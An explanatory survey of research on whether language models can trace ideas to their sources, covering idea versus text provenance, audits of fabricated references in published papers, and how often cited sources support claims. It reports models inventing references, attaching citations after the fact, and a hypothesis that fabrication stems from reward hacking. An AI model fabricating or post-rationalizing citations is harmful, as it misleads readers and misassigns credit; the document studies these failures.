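# Whether language models can trace the origins of ideas

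## What it means to say where an idea came from

Idea-level attribution means naming the work in which a concept, method or argument originated, even if the wording has changed. Scholars do this mostly by citation. Researchers use large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to search the literature, draft papers and write proofs. This complicates attribution because the resulting text can contain other people's ideas without any sign of whose they are.

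*The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined case. A scholar gives ChatGPT a few fragments of an argument, and the model returns a coherent paragraph. It seems to the scholar to be what they had been trying to say all along, so they edit it a little and put it in their essay. The paragraph's ideas, and their order, closely match an obscure paper, "Smith (1975)", which the scholar has never heard of. Smith's paper was in the model's training text, but the model does not mention it and may be unable to trace the paragraph back to it. The essay therefore uses, without citation, ideas that Smith worked out half a century ago. Whether this wrongs Smith is disputable, and the answer depends partly on whether and how her paper influenced the essay.

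### Wording and idea

The essay makes the same argument as Smith's paper, but the two need not share a single sentence, because an argument can be reworded without changing. If they share none, software that searches for copied strings of words will find nothing, because it tests text provenance, meaning the document from which someone copied or closely paraphrased wording.

A text can deliberately combine ideas from one source with wording from another. For *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-generated ideas, human writers produced 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated ones, without seeing the original text. The reverse happens whenever someone thinks up the content of a document and has a model write it. *IdeaLens* covers only whether a person or a machine supplied the ideas, and tracing an idea to a particular person, such as Smith, takes much more than that.

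Copyright law protects only an author's wording. Section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* excludes ideas, concepts, principles and discoveries, whatever form an author gives them. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction, applies the same limit to facts, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory. Smith's copyright therefore does not prevent anyone from restating her argument in new words.

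Academic rules can require a citation even when a paragraph complies with copyright law. For example, the US rule on misconduct in research supported by the Public Health Service defines plagiarism to include taking another person's ideas, processes or results without appropriate credit, as well as their words (Federal Register, 2024). Institutions must follow this rule for allegations they receive from January 1, 2026.

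### What a citation is for

Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, identifies at least three functions of scholarly citation: verification, credit and provenance. Verification means a reader can open the source and check the claim. Credit recognizes whoever did the intellectual work, and it matters because a scholar's reputation affects hiring, promotion and funding. Provenance shows where the information came from.

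Earp and colleagues extend the Smith case to show the everyday use of provenance. Suppose that García found a subtle error in Smith's argument in 1978, and that Müller repaired the argument in 1981. A reader who knows that the argument is Smith's can find both papers, but one who meets it unattributed in an essay drafted with ChatGPT has to rediscover García's objection or else repeat the mistake. Readers can therefore lose out even if they don't care whether Smith gets credit. In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, Radu and Rocher (2026) make a similar point, that authors who cite a famous figure and overlook the original source not only credit the wrong person but also show that they don't know the literature very well.

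Silvello criticizes research on citation by language models for dealing almost entirely with verification, which means checking whether the model pointed to a source that supports its claim. Verification matters, but a system could always cite a supporting source and never mention Smith, because some later textbook would support the claim just as well.

### Four questions about a citation

A reader can ask whether a work cited in AI-written text exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it influenced the output, and whether it was the first to state the idea. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

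Whether a cited work exists is the easiest question to settle. A citation to a work that does not exist is a fabricated reference. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that models that could not look anything up, especially early versions of ChatGPT, commonly made up titles and authors, and that these are relatively easy to spot.

A source supports a claim when its content establishes the claim. To check this, one compares the source with the claim's exact wording. Todd Carpenter, who directs the US standards body NISO, gives an example in The Scholarly Kitchen (2026). Authors regularly cite Einstein's 1905 paper "Does the Inertia of a Body Depend Upon its Energy-Content?" as the source of E = mc², but the formula itself is not in the paper. The paper therefore doesn't support a claim about the formula, though it may support one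 about inertia and energy.

A source influenced an output if the output would have been different, or less likely, without it. For a document in the model's input, this compares two probabilities:

p(output | input with the document) and p(output | input without the document).

For a document in the training data, the comparison is with a second model trained without that document, which is far more expensive to obtain. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls support "corroborative" attribution and influence "contributive" attribution, because two research communities had been using "attribution" for both. An astronomy page can corroborate a model's figure of 3,475 kilometres for the moon's diameter even if the page was never in the training data. Conversely, methods for estimating influence sometimes pick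 out training documents whose content has nothing to do with the answer.

Priority means having published an idea first, whether or not later authors learned it from that publication. According to 4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025), a blog post replying to worries about lost provenance, academic citations have always tracked priority. Authors who don't cite the first paper on an idea get emails about it, and reviewers may ask for the reference. They are much less likely to hear about leaving out a paper that merely helped them. Authors credit helpful conversations in the acknowledgements, which nobody counts when hiring.

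The post's example is Yang–Mills theory in physics, which is named after Yang and Mills because they published first. But Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and to have done most of the key calculations. He did not publish because the theory seemed to him unable to describe the real world. There is evidence that Yang had read a letter from Pauli on the subject, so Pauli probably influenced the theory even though Yang and Mills have priority. The post seems right about what academics enforce, but it does not follow that influence is unimportant. A commenter under the post objected that people come to understand an idea by working back through references, which is more or less what García and Müller illustrate.

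A cited source can exist and support a sentence without having influenced it or been the first to make the point. Suppose a model writes that scientists see further because they stand on the shoulders of those who came before. A search tool then finds a blog post from last month that makes the same point and attaches it as a citation. The post exists and supports the sentence, but it cannot have influenced it, because the model had finished its training before the post appeared and wrote the sentence before the tool found it. The post was also not the first to make the point. Isaac Newton used the image in a letter to Robert Hooke in 1675, and variations of it date back to the 12th century, as Carpenter points out in The Scholarly Kitchen, so even a citation to Newton would miss the origin. Carpenter adds that some AI tools do work in this order, generating the statement first and adding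 citations afterwards.

### How a language model produces text

Influence is hard to establish because of how these systems work. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model, in the technical sense, as a model that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. In the book's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. The system then draws one word at random according to those probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, and this time "the" gets 0.77. The system produces long answers by repeating these steps. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce a paragraph that resembles Smith's paper one time and a different paragraph the next, so the definition of influence has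 to allow for "less likely" as well as "different".

Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. In other languages they tend to be shorter. For example, "Trägheit" (inertia), in the German title of Einstein's 1905 paper, takes three tokens.

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. In the main phase, pretraining, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text from the ones before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The square root of 4 is". A model that gets better at predicting the next token there has picked up some arithmetic, and it picks up facts about authors and books in the same way.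 A later phase, instruction tuning, trains the model on hundreds of thousands of questions with answers and other instructions.

The sizes of a model and its training text matter to anyone trying to find Smith's work in the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter. An article of 10,000 tokens would make up less than a billionth of that text. No group of parameters belongs to the article. Training on it slightly adjusts parameters that earlier documents had already shaped, and every later document adjusts them again. Parametric memory is what a model can reproduce from its parameters without being shown a document. It contains a great deal of knowledge but no index of where that knowledge came from.

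Embeddings let a system deal with an idea apart from its wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token or a whole passage, and training adjusts these lists so that items with similar uses get similar numbers. This follows an old principle from linguistics, that a word's meaning can be guessed from the words around it. Someone who first meets "difficult" in sentences about steep hills and decisions can guess its meaning if they have often seen "hard" in similar sentences. Two passages may likewise have similar embeddings while sharing few words, so a search program can find a paper that makes a familiar point in unfamiliar language. A close match shows that two passages resemble each other, but not which came first or whether the author of one ever saw the other.

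### Three routes from a source to an output

Earp and colleagues distinguish three ways Smith's ideas could have got into the scholar's paragraph. The scholar might have pasted in Smith's article, or another paper that cites it, without reading it properly. The system might have looked the ideas up. Or they might have come from parametric memory.

When the user supplies the source, the conversation is the record. Anyone who has the transcript and the attached files can check that they include Smith.

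Language models usually look things up through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a simple version in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They cut a collection of texts into passages of about 100 tokens, picked the five that best matched each question, and numbered them. They then instructed the model to answer from those passages alone and to end every sentence with the number of one passage. The passages affect the answer as any other input does, by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Such a system can also log what it searched for and what it found. Silvello considers retrieval the natural place to start on proper citation because the sources are still at hand when the system writes the answer. The link from a sentence to its source is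 available later only if someone designed the system to keep it.

A log of this sort proves that a document was in the input, but not that the model relied on it, because the model may also hold the same information in its parametric memory. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may equally have produced it from memory and then attached the document because the words matched, which they call post-rationalization. The sentence and the citation look the same in both cases. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The problem also extends to questions with less obvious answers. When Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words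 of a model's own answer into a passage it had not cited, the model moved its citation to that passage for 9 to 15 percent of the statements they tested on Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3 percent on a set drawn from the web. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger systems.

Parametric memory leaves no record of an idea's source. Silvello describes training data as "lost to citation" in practice, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that AI breaks the chain of attribution in a way that human writing did not. That may be too strong, because people have always been prone to cryptomnesia, in which they present an idea as new after forgetting that they encountered it before. Earp and colleagues also describe a human counterpart to the ChatGPT case, in which a senior colleague who read Smith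 decades ago, and has forgotten doing so, passes the idea on in conversation. The scholar who hears it is as unaware of Smith as the one who used ChatGPT. The biggest change is probably how often this can happen.

Even a complete list of a model's training documents would not establish where an idea in its output came from. Earp and colleagues compare three sources. The Bible appears so often in training text that it strongly influences a model, which may well reproduce it word for word. "Jones (2005)", a well-known paper in a small field, probably influenced an output that reflects its main ideas. Smith's single obscure article has a much weaker claim to influence. A model with extensive general knowledge could arrive at her argument by chance, and might have written the same paragraph if she had never published. If it would have, Smith still has priority, but her paper did not influence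 the essay.

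## Whether the cited work exists

Anyone who doubts a reference can search for its title, but researchers often don't. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 researchers. Of those who write papers, 41.5 percent admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7 percent of those who review papers did not check references thoroughly. Fabricated references have been published, and several groups have counted them.

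### How a model invents a reference

A paper at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing, cites an article called "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback". The reference lists Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black as the authors and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, volume 10, as the journal. The researchers and the journal are real, but the article does not exist, and the link in the reference leads to a paper by other people on another subject. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) includes this reference as an example.

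Nobody can prove that a language model wrote this entry, but a model could easily produce one like it. A model writes a reference one token at a time. As Xu and colleagues explain, certain surnames, venues and technical terms are probable in text about a given field, and references follow a rigid format, so the model can combine these pieces into a convincing reference. A field has only a few major journals, so the model will probably name a real one. But a title can continue in thousands of plausible ways, and the training text may contain the correct title only a handful of times. Unless the paper is famous, its real title may be no more probable than an invented one.

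Much the same happens inside references to real papers. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, examined references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97 percent and the year in 96 percent, but the author list was right in only 52 percent. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the co-authors. This may be because other papers cite a work as "Smith et al.", so the training text contains the first author's name far more often than the co-authors' names.

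Invented references also tend to change from one attempt to the next. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, sent ten models the same requests for references three times. Of the references that appeared in at least two attempts, 89 percent matched a real publication, compared with 29 percent of those that appeared in only one.

A model could answer that it has no reference instead of inventing one. Whether it does seems to depend partly on its training after pretraining. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve publicly downloadable models. A third of the questions had no correct citation, because they asked about works that do not exist. Three of the models had only been pretrained, and nine had also had instruction tuning or further training. In those nine, adding a request for at least two citations raised the share of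 answers with a fabricated reference from 34 to 74 percent. Asking instead for a longer answer, without mentioning sources, raised it only to 45 percent. In the three pretrained-only models, the request for citations lowered the share from 9 percent to below 1, partly because they rarely cited anything. In a fourth such model that Naboulsi added later, the share rose.

Naboulsi hypothesizes that the fabrication comes from reward hacking, in which a model learns to do whatever earns a high score in training, even when that defeats the purpose of the score. Someone who rates answers without looking up the sources will rate a fake reference as highly as a real one. But most of the rise in fabrication had already happened by the end of the first stage of the extra training, in which a model imitates sample answers and nobody scores the answers it writes. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking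 is possible but unproven. The models may simply be following instructions, supplying two citations because the user asked for two.

### Fabricated and corrupted references

A corrupted reference, unlike a fabricated one, names a real work but gets the year, the journal or some of the authors wrong. A reader can correct it by looking the work up, but until someone does, any co-authors it leaves out go without credit.

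Researchers differ on which faulty references count as fabricated. Naboulsi counts a real work cited with the wrong year as real, but a real title listed with another work's authors as fabricated, because no work has both. Topaz and colleagues would accept that title if its identifier worked, and would score the authors separately. Sakai and colleagues count a reference as hallucinated if at least two details, such as the title and the authors, match no reliable source, even if a similar paper exists.

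The choice of pass mark can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. Naser's software scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record. With a pass mark of 80, the ten models had hallucination rates of 11 to 57 percent. With 65, the range was 9 to 24 percent, and the rate for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 fell from 57 percent to 23. Naser also had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between the two marks, and it found that 71 were genuine. The lower rates are therefore probably closer to the share of references that don't exist. Only 6 percent of the references that failed the stricter test bore no resemblance to any publication in the databases.

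### Fabricated references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It includes papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before journal review, and a tenth of the recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. Zhao's team searched for each cited title in two large databases, used a language model to remove references to non-academic material, corrected badly extracted titles, and finally searched Google Scholar.

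Some real references always fail a search like this, because of formatting problems or because no database lists the source. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall rate of hallucinated references instead of judging each one. The share of unmatched titles had been fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they took that share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for all of 2025. That number is less exact than it looks, because it assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

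The circumstantial evidence that language models caused this excess is fairly strong, though it is not proof. On arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers. Most of the affected papers had a few bad references among many good ones, as one would expect if authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking each one. Journals caught few of the bad references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85 percent of the hallucinated references were still there.

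Sakai and colleagues checked 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. Their software looked at references that seemed to point to papers from these conferences or on arXiv, and flagged any whose title had no match in the databases with a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is identical. The researchers then checked the 2,950 flagged papers by hand and confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 of them, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. There are probably more, since the software did not look at every reference.

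In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a letter by Topaz and colleagues, "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers", which covers papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), the team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article, which excluded 23 percent of the 125.6 million references. Among the other 97.1 million, they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

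Topaz and colleagues could not determine what caused the fabricated references. According to Practical Neurology, the team's possible explanations include careless use of AI, paper mills and deliberate misconduct. The researchers estimated how many of the references they flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they missed. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the flagged papers had not been corrected.

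### Why the audits give different rates

Two of these audits cover PubMed Central, and their results differ widely. The excess that Zhao and colleagues found there in August 2025 comes to about one reference in 370, while the *Lancet* figures come to one in 24,000. Part of the gap exists because the *Lancet* total includes 2023, when fabricated references were still rare, but most of it is probably because the *Lancet* sample included only references with PubMed identifiers. An article that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the sample only if it carried another paper's identifier. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues would be too high if ordinary matching errors had also become more common since 2022.

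Counting papers instead of references makes the problem look much bigger. At EMNLP 2025, 154 of 4,167 papers (3.7 percent) had at least one hallucinated reference. The 4,167 papers contain about 178,000 references, so if each affected paper had only one hallucinated reference, the rate per reference would be 0.09 percent.

Three other audits of computing conferences also count papers. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references from eight venues in AI and computer security. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compares four high-performance computing conferences before and after ChatGPT. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and colleagues, 2026) examines computing education research, including the field's Technical Symposium.

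| Audit | Literature | Earlier papers affected | Later papers affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL, EMNLP | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Bienz and colleagues | High-performance computing | none (2021) | 3.7% (2025) |
| Denny and colleagues | Technical Symposium | 3 references (2025) | 2.3%, 17 references (2026) |
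| Retraction Watch, on the *Lancet* letter | Biomedicine | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |

The rates at the computing conferences are within a few percentage points of each other and well above the rate in biomedicine. Part of that gap comes from the *Lancet* team's narrower search, but Zhao and colleagues, who used one method throughout, also found markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences. The rates also depend on definitions, since the 3.7 percent for high-performance computing includes papers whose only fault was a reworded title for a real article. People cited untraceable works before language models existed, so the increase in the rate is better evidence of AI use than the rate itself.

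### What models produce when asked

Audits of published papers miss the reference errors that authors catch before publication. Topaz and colleagues tested models directly by removing a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asking 26 models to supply it. The models had no web search, and the newest came out in May 2026. The reference was fabricated in 55 percent of the 24,518 responses and correct in every detail in only 15 percent. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated the reference in 35 percent of their responses and got every detail right in 32 percent.

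Models varied widely around these averages. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated references 98 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10 percent, but it declined about half the requests, and 21 percent of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined and had a fabrication rate of 13 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 got everything right most often, in 55 percent of its responses, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.5.

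In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. They asked for short literature reviews, in which a model can choose works it knows well. Filling a gap in a specific passage may require an obscure work, so comparing their rates with those from that task could hide improvement since then. Naser gave older and newer models the same requests, with mixed results. On the more lenient count, OpenAI's small model improved from 17 percent (GPT-4o-mini) to 9 percent (GPT-5-mini), while Anthropic's got slightly worse, from 19 percent (Haiku 3.5) to 23 percent (Haiku 4.5). All ten models did worse when Naser asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones, presumably because older works appear more often in training text.

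Naser also tested whether models give references without being asked. The ten models each answered 303 questions with no request for sources, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. The software counted strictly, so it could have missed a passing mention of an author and a year. Naser infers that the request causes the fabrication. That is reasonable, but people can ask for references without using the word "citation", for example by asking for a literature review. In Naboulsi's experiment, 68 percent of answers cited something even without the added instruction, because the questions themselves asked for works.

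### Looking references up

Language models can make mistakes in references even when they can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for the full references. Since the papers existed and the prompt named them, this tested only the details. The models got every field right in 51 percent of the references. Most of the errors were omissions, and fewer than 2 percent of the fields contained invented information. The models got 93 percent of the fields right for much-cited papers but only 65 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026, so they seem to have relied on memory even with search available.

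Rao and Callison-Burch then fetched the official record of each paper with ordinary software and had the models revise their references to match. This raised the share of fully correct references to 78 percent. The method worked less well when the model searched and revised in a single step, because the model then introduced errors into more of the fields that had been correct.

Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with links, can still invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems, mostly from 2025. Between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses the systems cited did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The two research agents averaged 10.7 percent, against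 4.8 percent for the simpler search systems, but the difference was entirely due to Google's agent, at 13.3 percent. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5 percent.

Most of these errors are easy to prevent. When the researchers gave three models a small program for testing links before they answered, the share of dead links fell from 16 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged as dead.

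Search also helps in longer conversations. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found that search cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from about 60 percent of claims to about 30 percent. Their count includes claims that a real source does not support, so the rate of fabricated references must be lower.

Editors who want to screen reference lists face a different difficulty, because nearly all references are real. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.4 percent of references to real papers have a similarity of 0.9 or lower. But if one reference in a thousand is fabricated, roughly the EMNLP rate, the test would flag about 40 real references in every 10,000 along with the 10 fabricated ones. Sakai and colleagues had this problem, confirming a hallucination in only a tenth of the papers they flagged, although the share was 77 percent for papers with four or more flagged references.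 Sixteen people took about a month to check the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues flagged. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of reference-checking tools, notes that the ICLR 2026 conference also reported a significant rate of false alarms from its automated checker. Software can narrow down the list, but for now a person has to decide which of the flagged references are fabricated.

The databases are also becoming less reliable as evidence. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that they could not link to any real publication. Their own audit accepted a title if several papers cited it, so it would miss a fabrication that had spread. Bienz and colleagues could not find one cited title in any journal or proceedings, but they found it on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers. The upload had empty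 figures and bulleted lists in place of paragraphs, and its date was the submission deadline for the conference paper that cited it.

### Who gets the credit for invented papers

A fabricated reference often credits a real person with work they never did. Zhao and colleagues compared the names in hallucinated arXiv references with those in real references from the same month and field. The names in hallucinated references were 22 percent less likely to match any known researcher, which indicates that many of the names are invented. Those that did match belonged to people with 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than the researchers in the real references. These people were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be men, though Zhao and colleagues call the evidence on gender only suggestive.

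The bias towards prominent researchers fits the way models produce references, since a name that appears often in a field's papers is a probable next token. Zhao and colleagues see signs of a similar bias in the real references that appear alongside the hallucinated ones. The papers that contain hallucinated references tend to have less established authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers.

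Smith, the obscure author from 1975, is unlikely to receive even undeserved credit in this way. These checks also wouldn't reveal that her paper is missing, because each one starts from a reference that the essay lists. The essay that unknowingly repeats her argument could have forty references, all real and correctly cited, and it would pass.

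## Whether the cited source supports the claim

Links in AI-written reports usually work and lead to a page on the right subject, but the page often doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them research questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims attached to them, depending on the model.

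### From the question to the citation

A chatbot with web search first decides whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. A model that does not search can draw only on what it learned in training, so it has no retrieved page to cite.

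When a model searches, it turns the prompt into one or more short queries. Nearly 80 percent of the users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. The model can read the first results and search again, and its later queries tend to be more specific about dates, places and names.

A search program then finds matching passages and ranks them, often in two stages. Wallat and colleagues first retrieved the 30 Wikipedia passages whose words best matched the question. A slower program then re-ranked them by comparing embeddings, and the model received the top five. A cut-off like this can exclude the evidence. In one set of questions used in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), the top five passages covered only 57 percent of the answers.

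The model's input now contains the question, the numbered passages and an instruction to cite them. The model writes citation numbers one token at a time, just as it writes words, so it can put the wrong number after any sentence. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited only 13 percent of the pages its searches returned, DeepSeek 34 percent and Grok 2 percent.

Other systems write the answer first and then search for a source for each sentence. Of the methods in the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) that use outside documents, 18 percent work this way, while 58 percent retrieve the documents before writing. Gao and colleagues tried a simple version, in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a program attached the closest passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as accurate as usual, but the passages fully supported only 27 percent of the sentences, compared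 with 74 percent when ChatGPT had the passages while writing.

More careful methods do better. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) tested a method that adds citations after writing, searching repeatedly and verifying the citations it adds. On questions from the same benchmark, it supplied 75 percent of the expected citations, while a method that cites during writing supplied 37 percent. On a set of factual claims, citing during writing was more accurate but found far fewer of the expected sources. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses, though they tested almost all the methods on one small, eight-billion-parameter model.

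### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition. A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if the system provides a passage *P* and an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*".

In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers that he was 25. The cited passage gives his date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The answer is attributable to the passage, even though the reader has to do the subtraction. The reader also needs the conversation to know who "he" is in "he was 25 years old."

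By design, the definition does not require the passage to be true, so a web page with a false statement fully supports an answer that repeats it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore treats the adequacy of a source as a separate question, which depends on factors like the study's design, its age and the patients it covered.

Gao and colleagues measure support with two scores in their benchmark, ALCE. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their cited passages taken together. A sentence with no citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that meet two conditions. The cited sentence must be fully supported, and either the citation's passage supports the sentence by itself or the sentence's other citations do not support it without that passage. Both scores rely on a language model trained to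 detect whether one text implies another.

Suppose that a system writes four sentences about Harrison's album and cites five pages, A to E:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Full support? | Citations that count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. | A (names the album) | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| He was 25 when it came out. | B (his birth date), C (the release date), D (neither) | Yes | 2 of 3 |
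| Critics admired it. | E (no mention of critics) | No | 0 of 1 |
| It was the soundtrack to a film. | None | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60 percent. B and C both count because the reader needs both to work out Harrison's age. The last sentence is true, but it lowers recall because the reader has nothing to check it against.

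A system can score high on both measures by copying. Gao and colleagues found that using the top search result as the answer, and citing it, gave almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE also scores whether the answer is fluent and correct.

### How often sources support the claims

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang carried out the first large audit of commercial systems, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat and had 34 people check the answers. The citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentence. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the two measures.

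Amani and colleagues provide more recent evidence from ordinary conversations. They split each answer into individual claims and compared these with the text of every page the search returned. The citation immediately after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases, depending on the platform. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any of the returned pages.

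The uncited pages matter most for credit because the system had a supporting source and left it out, although some of the claims those pages support may have come from the model's training instead. Claims with no support were the least accurate. On ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them.

Results vary even more among deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that 40 to 80 percent of the agents' citations were accurate, depending on the system. The study used GPT-5 to judge whether sources supported the claims. GPT-5's judgments agreed only moderately with those of human checkers (a correlation of 0.62), so small differences between systems mean little.

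In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, with cited sources supporting 77 percent of its claims. The figure was 54 percent for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, 49 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48 percent for GPT-5.4. The scoring was harsh because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a citation meant only for the last sentence could fail several times.

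This may also affect Onweller and colleagues' most striking result. As they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the decline to information overload, but if the longer searches also led to reports with more sentences per citation, the scoring rule would cause some of it.

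*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced where the errors arise in three publicly available systems. In each system, searcher agents summarize web pages, researcher agents combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit.

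In AI-Q, 85 percent of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator. About 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors, where it used information from its notes with a missing or incomplete citation. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original web pages. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, mostly invented content, often attaching a precise statistic to a source that did not contain it.

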